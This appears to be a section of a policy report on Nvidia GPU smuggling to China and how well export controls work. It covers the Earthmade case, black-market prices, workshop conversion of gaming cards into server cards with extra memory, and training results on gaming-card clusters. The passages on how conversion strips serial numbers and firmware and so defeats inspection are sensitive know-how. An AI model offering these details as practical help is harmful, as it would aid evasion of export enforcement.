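The larger case became public on October 1, 2026, when authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a technology company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes all of the goods as servers containing GPUs. A grand jury had indicted Lui two days earlier for smuggling, conspiracy to violate export controls, and conspiracy to launder money. The two conspiracy counts carry up to 20 years in prison each, and the smuggling count carries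 up to 10.

Prosecutors allege that Lui and others bought the servers in 2023 and 2024, gave manufacturers false documents about the customers, and sent the goods to China through countries including Malaysia and Singapore. According to *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026), from the local news site MyNewsLA, two Malaysian companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, but in the one transaction prosecutors describe in detail, they mention only a buyer based in China.

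The number of gaming cards in this total, if any, is unclear. *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA smuggling scheme* (Connor, 2026) reported that the case names both models. But the RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025, after the alleged purchases, so prosecutors may have listed it as an example of controlled hardware. The RTX 4090 could have been in the shipments, since companies build servers around gaming cards.

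The price of one order suggests that gaming cards were at most a small part of it. In January 2024 Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. Eight H100s, the usual number in a large AI server, would have cost $200,000 to $320,000 at 2023 prices, while eight RTX 4090s cost about $12,800 at their launch price. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, found that Earthmade's website offered mostly Supermicro-based servers, which is consistent with either kind of chip. The $300 million is therefore a poor measure of gaming-card smuggling, and nobody has published a figure for the gaming cards alone.

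Other large cases involve only data center chips. Fortune (2026) describes one in which smugglers sent 400 A100s to China. It also reports the arrest of a Supermicro co-founder over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme, and he has pleaded not guilty. Gaming cards may appear so rarely because smugglers prefer data center chips, which are worth more per crate. Investigators may also miss gaming cards more often, because a buyer can collect them from shops a few at a time without telling a manufacturer who the final customer is.

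Dollar values also understate the importance of gaming cards. Because the cards are much cheaper for their speed, they can make up a small share of a case's value but a large share of its theoretical computing power.

Lawful purchases still far exceed what prosecutors have alleged, measured by theoretical speed. If every server in the Earthmade case cost $281,000 and held eight H100s, $300 million would have bought about 8,500 chips, with the same total theoretical speed as about 28,000 RTX 5090 D V2s. The alleged Supermicro scheme was about eight times larger, so on the same assumptions it would equal fewer than 240,000 V2s. Chinese companies reportedly bought more than a million lawful cards in one year. The average card in that total may be slower than a V2, but the lawful cards would still have more total theoretical speed if they were half as fast. This comparison doesn't account for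 H100s working together much better than gaming cards do.

### What Gamers Nexus found in Asia

Court papers describe exporters but contain little about what happens once a card arrives. To find the buyers, Gamers Nexus reporters spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Taipei and other cities, and recorded more than 12 hours of interviews. They published the results as a video in August 2025, shortly after the ALX arrests, and as an article that December.

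Reporters met people at almost every stage of the trade, including middlemen who connect sellers with buyers, owners of small trading companies, and users, one of them an economics professor building a data center. Repair shops took working chips out of dead cards, and some rebuilt cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. In the United States, the reporters spoke with a Chinese national who bought graphics cards, removed the GPUs and shipped them to Chinese companies, which breaks US export law.

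The reporters argue that "black market" is an American label. US law makes the export an offense, but the people they met in China saw themselves as part of an ordinary market. The repair shops fix whatever customers bring in, which sometimes includes controlled GPUs. Several people answered questions about the rules with the same Chinese idiom, "open one eye, close one eye", meaning to turn a blind eye. This attitude limits US enforcement, which can reach the exporter in California but depends on Chinese cooperation to reach the repair shop in Shenzhen.

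The investigation is good evidence that the chain from smuggler to user exists and that traders there are willing to discuss it openly, but weaker evidence of the trade's size. Each interviewee led the reporters to the next, so they saw one connected network and could not know its share of the market. Gamers Nexus values the trade at billions of dollars a year, but that figure covers all high-end AI GPUs, of which gaming cards are only a part.

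### What prices say about scarcity

Street prices give a rough idea of how well the controls restrict supply. If smugglers could bring in as much hardware as buyers wanted, competition would push Chinese prices down toward the US price plus the cost and risk of smuggling. Mujtaba reports black-market prices that traders gave the Financial Times in the first half of 2026 for two controlled products. One is a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 data center chips. The other is the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with the same type of chip as the RTX 5090 but three times the memory.

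| | US price | Price in China | China price relative to US price | China price per GB of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 server, 2.1 TB | $400,000 | $1.1 million | 2.75 times | About $520 |
| RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB | Up to $13,250 | $18,000 to $20,000 | 1.4 to 1.5 times | $190 to $210 |

The card costs 130,000 yuan in China. Mujtaba converts this to roughly $20,000, but the exchange rate implied by the server's price gives about $18,000.

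Data center hardware is evidently much scarcer in China than the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card. The price of a B300 server doubled within six months amid strong demand and a US crackdown on smuggling. The card is small, and buyers can turn to lawful models if its price climbs too far, which probably keeps its premium down. The difference in premiums also gives buyers a reason to switch from servers to cards. In the United States, memory in the B300 server costs about 1.4 times as much per gigabyte as in the RTX PRO 6000, but on the Chinese black market it costs about 2.5 times as much. Traders told the Financial Times that customers were buying a wider range of Nvidia products, including gaming cards that workshops can modify for AI.

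Export controls only partly explain the card's high price in China. Its US price had also risen by more than 50%, from at most about $8,800, because AI companies around the world wanted it. Global shortages therefore account for at least 40% of the gap between that earlier US price and the Chinese price. The RTX 5090 is probably scarce for similar reasons, but its price may not rise in the same way because its 32 GB of memory makes it less useful for large models.

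By November the black-market price of a B300 "rack" had reached $2.8 million, according to Downing. A rack can hold several servers, so the $2.8 million and the $1.1 million from June may not be prices for the same product. If they are, the price rose by about 150% in five months.

### What changes demand

The Chinese government has tried to reduce demand for Nvidia hardware and wants companies to buy chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, called some American graphics products a security risk and asked whether they contained backdoors, hidden ways for outsiders to control them. That September, according to the Financial Times, it told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a server card that Nvidia had designed for China. The government also refused import permits for the 5090 D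 V2, a gaming card.

The companies have complied only in part. Tom's Hardware reported that China doubled its production of AI chips in 2026, but that its largest technology companies still want more than domestic factories can supply. Software also keeps buyers with Nvidia, because most programs written for its data center chips can run on an RTX 5090 with few changes, whereas moving them to a Huawei chip can take months of engineering. Official pressure may make gaming cards more attractive, since a company can buy them from ordinary traders without placing one conspicuous order. Demand for the cards will probably fall if Chinese chips become plentiful and their software improves, but neither had happened by late 2026.

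The United States could also reduce demand for gaming cards by allowing sales of better chips. Since January 2026, it has been willing to license the H200 for China case by case. The H200 has 141 GB of memory, so a company would need six 5090 D V2s to match the memory of one H200. Besides customer screening, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product, and the sale must not reduce the supply available to American customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

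The policy seems to have done little to relieve the shortage. By June, Nvidia expected no revenue from China even though the United States had approved H200 sales, according to a report that Mujtaba cites. Chinese officials who want companies to use domestic chips can still discourage them from buying H200s, even when the United States permits the sale. If H200s had arrived in large numbers, the purchase of a million gaming and workstation cards would be hard to explain, because those cards are awkward substitutes.

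Renting Nvidia chips in other countries, the other main alternative, is becoming harder. Downing reported on November 9 that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners now face a quota requiring 51% of their business to be non-Chinese. On November 19, BIS's new rule on remote access began requiring licenses to supply large data centers that serve Chinese companies. A Chinese developer who loses rented capacity in Malaysia has to find hardware at home, where lawful cards are already scarce. Both measures therefore make diversion more profitable and give workshops more reason to turn whatever gaming cards they can find into server hardware.

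## How gaming cards are rebuilt for servers

Workshops in China turn a gaming card into server hardware by moving its main chip and memory to a new board with a slimmer cooler. The chip stays the same, so a rebuilt card can calculate as fast as the original if the new cooler removes enough heat. Many workshops also add memory, which lets one card hold a larger AI model.

### A new board and cooler

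Gaming cards are hard to fit into servers because of their thickness and cooling, and some RTX 5090s take up as many as four slots, according to Spider's Web's *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (2026). The cards' power connectors are also often awkwardly placed for a server rack, according to TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards*.

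The workshop's board has the connector at the end of the card, where the cables are out of the way. A blower cooler uses a single fan to push air along the card and out of the back of the server. The rebuilt card is two slots thick, so eight slots can hold four rebuilt cards but only two of the thickest gaming cards. Rebuilt cards still exchange data with each other through the PCIe slot, as the rebuild doesn't add a faster link.

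MSI and a few other brands sold RTX 4090s with blower coolers, but these cards became almost impossible to find in China after the United States tightened its controls in late 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*. Workshops began making their own blower-cooled versions from ordinary gaming cards.

### How many cards workshops convert

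The best figures come from a factory manager who spoke to the Financial Times. The factory took apart about 1,000 GeForce cards in November 2023 and more than 4,000 in December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. Its main customers were public enterprises and small AI labs that had not stockpiled enough data center chips. These figures cover one factory in its busiest weeks, so they are weak evidence about the whole trade.

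Some of the early supply was lawful. Photographs from another factory in 2023 showed pallets of RTX 4090s that had reportedly arrived before the US restriction. Nvidia, however, made the RTX 5090 D for China instead of the full RTX 5090. Khan's *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090 Is Getting Turned Into AI* describes a video of a largely automated line that tests full RTX 5090s, moves their chips to new boards and tests them again. A large stock of full RTX 5090s in China suggests considerable diversion.

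More footage appeared in October 2026, and Spider's Web identified expensive Asus models and Nvidia's own Founders Edition cards in it. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) relays an estimate, based on the footage, that workshops convert thousands of cards a day. It is hard to believe that they sustain this rate, because even two thousand a day would be 730,000 a year, not far below the million lawful gaming and workstation cards of all models that Chinese AI companies reportedly bought in a year. Supply may also be shrinking, since Lilly's *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand* (2026) reported rumors that Nvidia was ending production of the RTX 5090.

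Workshops also convert weaker models. WhatPSU's *Custom GeForce RTX 50-Series Blower-Style GPUs Emerge on Taobao* describes converted cards on the Chinese shopping site, from the RTX 5090 and its China variants down to the RTX 5060 Ti.

### How workshops add memory

A GPU reads its memory through a fixed number of channels, and each channel connects to one or two memory modules. The total is therefore simple to calculate:

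memory = working channels × modules per channel × size of each module

The RTX 4090 has 12 memory channels with one 2 GB module on each, for a total of 24 GB. These modules are all on one side of the board. A board with modules on both sides fits two per channel, for a total of 48 GB. Nvidia uses the same two-sided layout, known as clamshell, on its professional cards.

The two modules share one channel, so the bandwidth does not change. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400* lists the 48 GB card's bandwidth as just over 1 TB per second, the same as the original's. A language model that fills all 48 GB can therefore produce at most about 21 tokens per second for a single user.

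The larger memory also needs modified firmware, the built-in software that starts the card. According to Tom's Hardware, repair technicians originally changed firmware to switch off faulty memory channels and save broken cards, and modders later found that similar changes let them add memory.

The table applies the formula to versions that sellers or visitors to factories have described.

| Card | Channels | Standard memory | Rebuilt memory | Modules needed | Evidence |
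|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 11 | 11 GB | 44 GB | 22 of 2 GB | One owner's benchmarks |
| RTX 3090 | 12 | 24 GB | 48 GB | 24 of 2 GB | Press reports of finished cards |
| RTX 4090 | 12 | 24 GB | 48 GB | 24 of 2 GB | Independent teardown and tests |
| RTX 5080 | 8 | 16 GB | 32 GB | 16 of 2 GB | Reports of cards on sale in China |
| RTX 4090 | 12 | 24 GB | 96 GB | 24 of 4 GB | One visitor's account |
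| RTX 5090 | 16 | 32 GB | 96 GB | 32 of 3 GB | Two listings, no published test |
| RTX 5090 | 16 | 32 GB | 128 GB | 32 of 4 GB | One poster's reports |

Adding memory modules does not restore a memory channel that Nvidia has switched off. One owner of an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card from 2018, fitted 48 GB but could use only 44 GB, according to Windows Central's *User-modified NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2080 Ti upgrades to a monstrous 44GB*. Nvidia had switched off one of the chip's 12 channels, and the other 11 support only 44 GB.

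The same limit probably applies to the RTX 5090 D V2, which has 12 working memory channels where the RTX 5090 has 16. A two-sided board could raise its memory from 24 GB to 48 GB with 2 GB modules, or to 72 GB with 3 GB modules. But if Nvidia switched off the other four channels inside the chip, a workshop cannot restore the RTX 5090's bandwidth.

### Reports of 96 GB and 128 GB cards

A 96 GB RTX 5090 is technically possible, since Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 has that much memory and uses the same type of chip. The formula also fits a newer workstation card with 84 GB, which would need two 3 GB modules on each of 14 channels (TweakTown, *NVIDIA debuts RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell workstation GPU with 84GB of GDDR7*, 2026). Workshops can buy 3 GB modules, since a Chinese retailer has listed them (TweakTown, *Samsung 3GB GDDR7 memory modules on sale in China*).

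The price makes the first listing hard to believe. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba*, a Shenzhen manufacturer offered a 96 GB RTX 5090 on Alibaba in September 2026 for $3,888, 35% less than an ordinary RTX 5090 cost in the United States. Dexter (2026), in *GeForce RTX 5090 с 96 ГБ памяти начали продавать в Китае*, put the price of the official 96 GB card at up to $16,000 to $18,000. A workshop would have to pay for a chip, 32 memory modules, a board and labor, and would have little reason to charge so much less than the official card. The listed price may be meant only to attract inquiries.

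The second listing, in November, included a photograph of Samsung modules on both sides of a board. The Changsha seller dealt only with companies and required a confidentiality agreement, according to TecStudio's *RTX 5090 modificada aparece à venda com 96 GB de memória* (2026). The displayed price of about $900,000 was a placeholder, and nobody had published a test of a working card.

The Russian repair technician VIK-on believes the 96 GB RTX 5090 that appeared in China is based on the RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q, a workstation card that Nvidia ships with 96 GB of memory. HardverFokusz.hu's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026) reports that the modified card's chip is marked GB202-300, which Nvidia uses for the RTX 5090. A workshop may therefore have put a gaming chip on a copy of the workstation board. That would be plausible, but a photograph cannot show that the card works.

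The evidence for a 128 GB version is much weaker. It comes from one social media poster, who shared a screenshot and a price of $13,200. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 128 GB GPU Spotted* points out that the card would need 4 GB modules, which no memory maker was selling. HotHardware's *A GeForce RTX 5090 Modded With 128GB VRAM Commands An Eye-Watering Price* repeats the poster's explanation that the card uses prototype memory. The screenshot is also doubtful because it shows driver version 550.144.03, but Nvidia first supported the RTX 5090 in its later 570 series. An assessor should leave this card out of any estimate.

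The 96 GB RTX 4090 has the same problem with module size. According to TechSpot, a web developer saw one at a Shenzhen factory while exchanging a 24 GB card for a 48 GB one, and an employee said the 96 GB card was still in testing. Mujtaba later called it a one-off.

### What rebuilt cards cost

The 48 GB RTX 4090 shows why rebuilding cards is profitable. Tom's Hardware priced the board and cooler at $142 and twelve extra memory modules at $24 each, for a total of $430. With an RTX 4090 at its launch price of $1,599, the parts cost $2,029, and the finished card sold for about $3,320 in China. Nvidia's RTX 6000 Ada, a 48 GB workstation card with the same type of chip, launched at $6,800.

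Few workshops probably bought RTX 4090s at the launch price. A reader's comment under TechPowerUp's *Chinese Firms Equip GeForce RTX 5090D with Blower-Type Coolers for AI Workstations* (2025) describes buyers in Singapore and Malaysia who paid around $2,500 in cash for any working card. At that price, the workshop's margin falls from about $1,290 to $390, before labor and failed conversions. According to 3DTested, a worldwide memory shortage has since made extra modules harder to get.

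Buyers who mainly need memory don't always save money with a rebuilt gaming card. The Chinese retailer JD briefly listed an RTX 5090 with a blower cooler and the standard 32 GB for 35,999 yuan, roughly $5,000, according to Wccftech. It also listed the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB, for 76,999 yuan. The RTX 5090 cost about 1,125 yuan per gigabyte, compared with about 800 for the RTX PRO 6000.

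Cheaper conversions include a 32 GB RTX 4080 Super, which has twice the card's standard memory and sold for around 9,200 yuan in 2025, according to TweakTown.

### Speed, drivers and reliability

Independent testers have confirmed that the 48 GB RTX 4090 works. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* reported that the Russian YouTube channel My Computer took one apart and found memory on both sides of a board that closely resembled an RTX 3090's. Hardware Corner's *First Teardown* concluded that the card runs at normal RTX 4090 speed with standard Nvidia drivers. So buyers need no special software, although a later Nvidia driver could conceivably reject such cards.

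The main drawback in these tests was noise, which reached 65 decibels according to *RTX 4090 48GB VRAM Modded GPU In China Tested; Check Results* from Deltia's Gaming. That would annoy someone at a desk but matters little in a server room. Similarly, HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 4090 With A Blower-Style Cooler Gets Tested For Heat* reports that an owner tested a two-slot RTX 4090 from an unknown maker and found it loud and hot but nearly as fast as Nvidia's own design.

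Heat is a bigger concern for the RTX 5090, which can draw 575 watts, than for the RTX 4090, which can draw 450. TechPowerUp suspected a two-slot blower was too small for the 5090 D, but thought the card might run steadily at a lower voltage and clock speed. So a rebuilt RTX 5090 may be somewhat slower than a new one during long jobs.

Nobody has published failure rates for the rebuilt cards. Hardware Corner warns that they probably contain used chips, that workmanship may vary and that there is no official warranty. According to Tech Critter, Chinese data centers have refurbished 48 GB RTX 4090 Ds and sold them as if new because this earned more than renting them out. 3DTested's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* reported prices of up to $5,500. These sales suggest that many of the cards survived server use, but the ones that failed would not have been for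 sale.

### Consequences for export controls

Conversion weakens any limit that depends on the board. If BIS capped the memory of gaming cards, Nvidia could comply by fitting fewer or smaller modules, and a workshop could add more after the sale. The cap would still raise costs, especially while memory is scarce. A limit inside the chip, such as slower tensor cores or fewer working memory channels, is much harder to undo, so the bandwidth limit should be harder to get around than a memory cap.

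Conversion also separates the chip from information that could identify it. A gaming card has a serial number on its board and box, which the manufacturer can often trace to a distributor. The board also holds the firmware, which identifies the brand and model. When a workshop removes the chip, all of this stays behind, and only identifying features in the chip itself would remain with it.

The empty boards and coolers are also sold, some for less than $50 in 2023. According to the same TechPowerUp reader, traders put them back in their original packaging and sell them as display models, some of which are later used in frauds. Wccftech mentions a buyer who removed the chip and memory from an RTX 4090 and then returned the card to the seller. An inspector who finds the right serial number in a warehouse may therefore be looking at an empty card while its chip runs in a server elsewhere. To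 rule this out, the inspector would have to switch the card on or open it.

Rebuilding also makes import figures less informative. Each rebuilt card still has one main chip, so a complete count of imported cards would put an upper limit on the number of chips that came in on them. But it would not show how many ended up in servers or how much memory they have. For example, 10,000 RTX 4090s arrive with 240 TB of memory in total and could have 480 TB after conversion. A count of cards would also miss the chips that some sellers ship without a card, like those shipped by the US-based buyer whom Gamers Nexus met. Data centers also resell rebuilt cards, so even an accurate record of the first user goes out of date.

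## What a gaming card can do in AI training and inference

The third claim in the loophole argument is that gaming cards, in large numbers, can do important AI work. Whether they can depends on the job, because even a rebuilt card keeps its original arithmetic speed and slow links, which hinder some jobs only slightly and others a great deal.

### Gaming cards and data center chips compared

The table also includes the B200, a newer data center chip than the H100. Speeds are in TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second), without sparsity, for the mode that 16-bit training normally needs.

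| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit training speed (TFLOPS) | 165 | 210 | 989 | 2,250 |
| TPP | 5,285 | 6,704 | 15,832 | 36,000 |
| Memory | 24 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Link to other chips, both directions (GB per second) | 64 | 128 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Maximum power | 450 W | 575 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
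| Price | $1,599 at launch | $1,999 at launch | $25,000 to $40,000 in 2023 | $30,000 to $40,000 (Nvidia's 2024 estimate) |

An H100 is 2.4 times as fast as an RTX 5090 by TPP, but 4.7 times as fast in 16-bit training because the two cards handle accumulation differently.

To multiply two matrices, a tensor core multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the products, which may number in the thousands, to a running total. If the total has only 16 bits, small products can be lost to rounding. Above 2,048, standard 16-bit floating-point numbers are at least 2 apart, so adding 0.5 to 2,048 leaves 2,048. Such errors can spoil training, so developers usually keep the total in 32 bits. Data center chips do this at full speed, but GeForce cards drop to half speed. In the usual mode for 16-bit training, the RTX 5090's TPP would be 3,352, half its official figure.

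Nvidia chose this limit. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with the same type of chip, at 504 TFLOPS in the mode where the RTX 5090 reaches 210. The workstation card's TPP is only 20% higher.

The RTX PRO 5000, which Nvidia can sell in China without a license, may be faster in 16-bit training than the controlled RTX 5090. If it keeps full speed with 32-bit totals, as Nvidia's professional cards generally do, it reaches about 258 TFLOPS, 23% more than the 5090. Nvidia also had no need to slow this mode on the 5090 D and its V2 to meet the speed limit, because the mode's score of 3,352 is well below the limit of 4,800. The China variants may therefore train as fast as the original, but confirming that would require a benchmark.

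TPP is less misleading for other work. Inference can often use 16-bit totals, and the RTX 5090 runs 4-bit calculations at full speed even with 32-bit totals. If developers do more of their training with 4-bit numbers, TPP will overstate the card's performance less.

Gaming cards have also lost much of their price advantage. In September 2026 an RTX 5090 cost nearly $6,000 in the United States. With about $2,000 per card for the rest of the server, a buyer gets 26 TFLOPS of 16-bit training speed per $1,000. A $400,000 server with eight B300s, which are about as fast as B200s at 16 bits, provides 45 TFLOPS per $1,000. In China the gaming card is better value. A blower-cooled RTX 5090 at about $5,000 provides 29 TFLOPS per $1,000, while a B300 server at the black-market price of $1.1 million provides 16. These prices come from different months, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that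 gaming cards are a bargain mainly where export controls have made the alternatives expensive.

Electricity favors the data center chip everywhere. For the same 16-bit training speed, RTX 5090s draw about six times as much power as B200s.

### Where a large training job loses time

In a common setup, training a language model needs 16 bytes of memory per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the correction that training calculates) and 12 for the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. A model with 13 billion weights therefore needs 208 GB, which takes three H100s or nine RTX 4090s to hold. The cards also need room for activations, the results that each layer passes to the next, which training reuses to calculate the gradients.

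The developer therefore has to split the model across cards. In pipeline parallelism, each card holds a few consecutive layers and passes its activations to the next card. For a 4,096-token text and a 13-billion-weight model from Meta's open-weight Llama family, each transfer is about 42 MB and takes 1.3 milliseconds through an RTX 4090's PCIe slot. In tensor parallelism, every card holds a slice of every layer, so the cards must combine their results four times per layer. With 40 layers and eight cards, each card sends about 11.7 GB per text. That takes at least 0.37 seconds over PCIe, slightly longer than the calculation itself, but under 0.03 seconds over an H100's links. Developers therefore usually avoid tensor parallelism on gaming cards, though it is practical on H100s.

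Pipelines use little bandwidth but a lot of memory. The last card has nothing to do until the first texts reach it, and the first card has to wait for them to come back. To shorten these waits, the first card starts several texts early and stores the activations for all of them, which soon fills a 24 GB card. The developer can then either start fewer texts, which leaves cards idle, or discard activations and recalculate them later. Recalculating saves 90% of the activations' memory but adds 33% more calculation, according to *MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

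Large jobs also run several copies of the model on different texts, and the copies have to average their gradients after every step. Suppose eight RTX 5090s train a model with 7 billion weights, which produces 14 GB of gradients. In the usual method each card sends 2 × 7/8 × 14 GB, or 24.5 GB. The table gives the time this takes over different links. The two measured speeds are from a server that Luo and colleagues built with eight RTX 5090s, and the other rows use theoretical speeds.

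| Link | GB per second in one direction | Time per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| H100 NVLink | 450 | 0.05 seconds |
| PCIe 5.0, theoretical | 64 | 0.4 seconds |
| PCIe 5.0, measured with a modified driver | 27.3 | 0.9 seconds |
| PCIe 5.0, measured with the standard driver | 14.8 | 1.7 seconds |
| 100-gigabit Ethernet | 12.5 | 2 seconds |
| 10-gigabit Ethernet | 1.25 | 20 seconds |
| Home internet, 60 megabits per second upload | 0.0075 | 54 minutes |

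The standard driver is slower because it makes gaming cards exchange data through the server's main memory.

These delays matter less when the cards do more calculation between exchanges. A step of about half a million tokens takes the eight cards roughly 22 seconds at 60% of their usable speed, so even with the standard driver, the exchange adds only about 8% to that time. If the same step is spread over 64 cards, the calculation takes under 3 seconds, while the exchange takes at least as long as before. Engineers can hide part of the delay by sending the first gradients while the cards are still calculating the rest. This doesn't help at home internet speed, because the exchange takes nearly 150 times as long as the calculation.

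Using more chips also means more interruptions from failures. In ordinary training, every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next, so one dead card stops the whole job. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *Agora* (2026). Matching those chips' 16-bit speed would take about 77,000 RTX 5090s. If each card failed as often as an H100, the job would stop about every 40 minutes.

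### Measured results on gaming-card clusters

The best controlled comparison comes from Sun and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They connected eight servers, each with eight RTX 4090s, over a 100-gigabit network. Their software cuts each text into slices and starts calculating gradients sooner, so a card holds fewer activations at a time. With four slices per text, peak activation memory fell by more than 70%. They timed training steps for three sizes of Llama 2 and compared the results with the best times on 32 A100s, data center chips from 2020 with fast links.

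| Model | 64 RTX 4090s, seconds per step | 32 A100s, seconds per step | TFLOPS per RTX 4090 | TFLOPS per A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 3.17 | 3.22 | 112 | 220 |
| Llama 13B | 5.85 | 6.13 | 116 | 221 |
| Llama 34B | 17.04 | 16.17 | 102 | 214 |

Two RTX 4090s did about as much work as one A100. An eight-card server cost $30,000 with 4090s and $150,000 with A100s, so the 4090s gave about 2.5 times as much training per dollar. They used more electricity, but at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the A100s' electricity savings would have taken about 24 years to cover their higher price.

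The paper reports 35% utilization for the 13B model, meaning that each RTX 4090 achieved 116 of a theoretical 330 TFLOPS. The 330 figure applies only to calculations with 16-bit totals. Sun and colleagues used 32-bit totals, which limit the card to 165 TFLOPS, so the cards reached 70% of their limit, compared with 71% for the A100s. For this model, good software made up for almost all of the gaming cards' disadvantage in memory and links, and the remaining disadvantage was mostly the lower speed limit with 32-bit totals. With the 34B model, the gaming cards fell to 62% because each had only about 5 GB left for activations, while the A100s reached 69%.

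These were speed tests of 100 steps, so they produced no finished model. Sun and colleagues simulated clusters of up to 2,048 cards by giving their 64 cards smaller batches of text. This reproduces the idle time in a large pipeline but not the congestion or breakdowns of a large network. They estimated that a cluster of a thousand RTX 4090s would lose less than 5% of its time to failures, but they based this on A100 failure rates.

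Luo and colleagues, a Tsinghua team with some of the same members, did train a complete model. Puro-2B has 2 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, first on 24 RTX 5090s for about ten days and then on 96 for another week. Its average score over 15 tests was higher than that of Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model from 2024, and close to that of its successor, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The team chose RTX 5090s partly because policy and cost kept it from using Nvidia's newer data center chips, which is the substitution to expect if gaming cards are a loophole.

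Most of Puro-2B's calculations used 8-bit numbers. Each card sustained 238 TFLOPS in the first phase, or 73% of its maximum for that mix of 8-bit and 16-bit work. With 96 cards, the speed per card fell to 192 TFLOPS, about 59% of the maximum, because averaging gradients took up more of each step. The speed fell even with a small model and a 400-gigabit network, so larger clusters with ordinary Ethernet would probably do worse.

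The team puts the cost at $6,900, or 22,514 card-hours at $0.31 each, excluding failed runs, earlier experiments, data preparation and salaries. The team also claims that its cards provide 2.7 times as much computing per dollar as an H200. But it compares its own hardware and electricity costs, spread over five years, with the public rental price of an H200, which presumably includes the rental company's profit.

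Other groups have worked on single machines. *LLMQ* (2025) trains in 8-bit precision on a workstation with four RTX 4090s. It moves data with the cards' separate copy circuits, so their arithmetic units can keep calculating. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) uses a server with eight RTX 4090s and 800 GB of ordinary memory, more than four times the cards' combined memory.

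No published test comes near the size of a leading model. A useful yardstick is a training run by Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 23 billion of its 535 billion weights for each token. The run was to last about three months on 11 GB200 NVL72 systems (792 chips) and take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). At 192 TFLOPS each, about 1,800 RTX 5090s could do as many operations in the same time.

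They would be unlikely to sustain that speed. At 16 bytes per weight, training the model takes 8.6 TB, which would fill 268 RTX 5090s before counting activations. The experts would sit on different cards, which would have to exchange tokens in layer after layer, and PCIe handles that kind of traffic worst.

IAPS estimated that data center GPUs would be about three times as fast as consumer GPUs at training large models in 2025, and five times as fast by 2035. Sun and colleagues' results fit a low figure for a comparison with an old chip like the A100. But a B200 is almost 11 times as fast as an RTX 5090 in 16-bit arithmetic, even before accounting for the RTX 5090's slower links.

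### Training with little communication

DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets groups of chips exchange data far less often. Each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends the difference between its new weights and the shared starting point. The groups average these differences, update the shared model and start again. Groups can train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In the earlier example, a 20-second exchange over 10-gigabit Ethernet would add an average of 0.2 seconds per step if it happened every 100 steps.

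The loss grows with the number of groups. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern held, 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing power as a single data center to get the same result, but nobody has tested the method at that scale.

The largest known training run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers on a blockchain network trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Their method also compresses each update. It sends the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, and saves the rest to add to later updates. This comes to about 0.22 bits per weight instead of 32, a 146-fold reduction. The participants computed for 20 minutes at a time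 and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so the chips were working 94.5% of the time.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, wrote that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned by 2026. Training it took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, less than a fifth of Marin's planned total.

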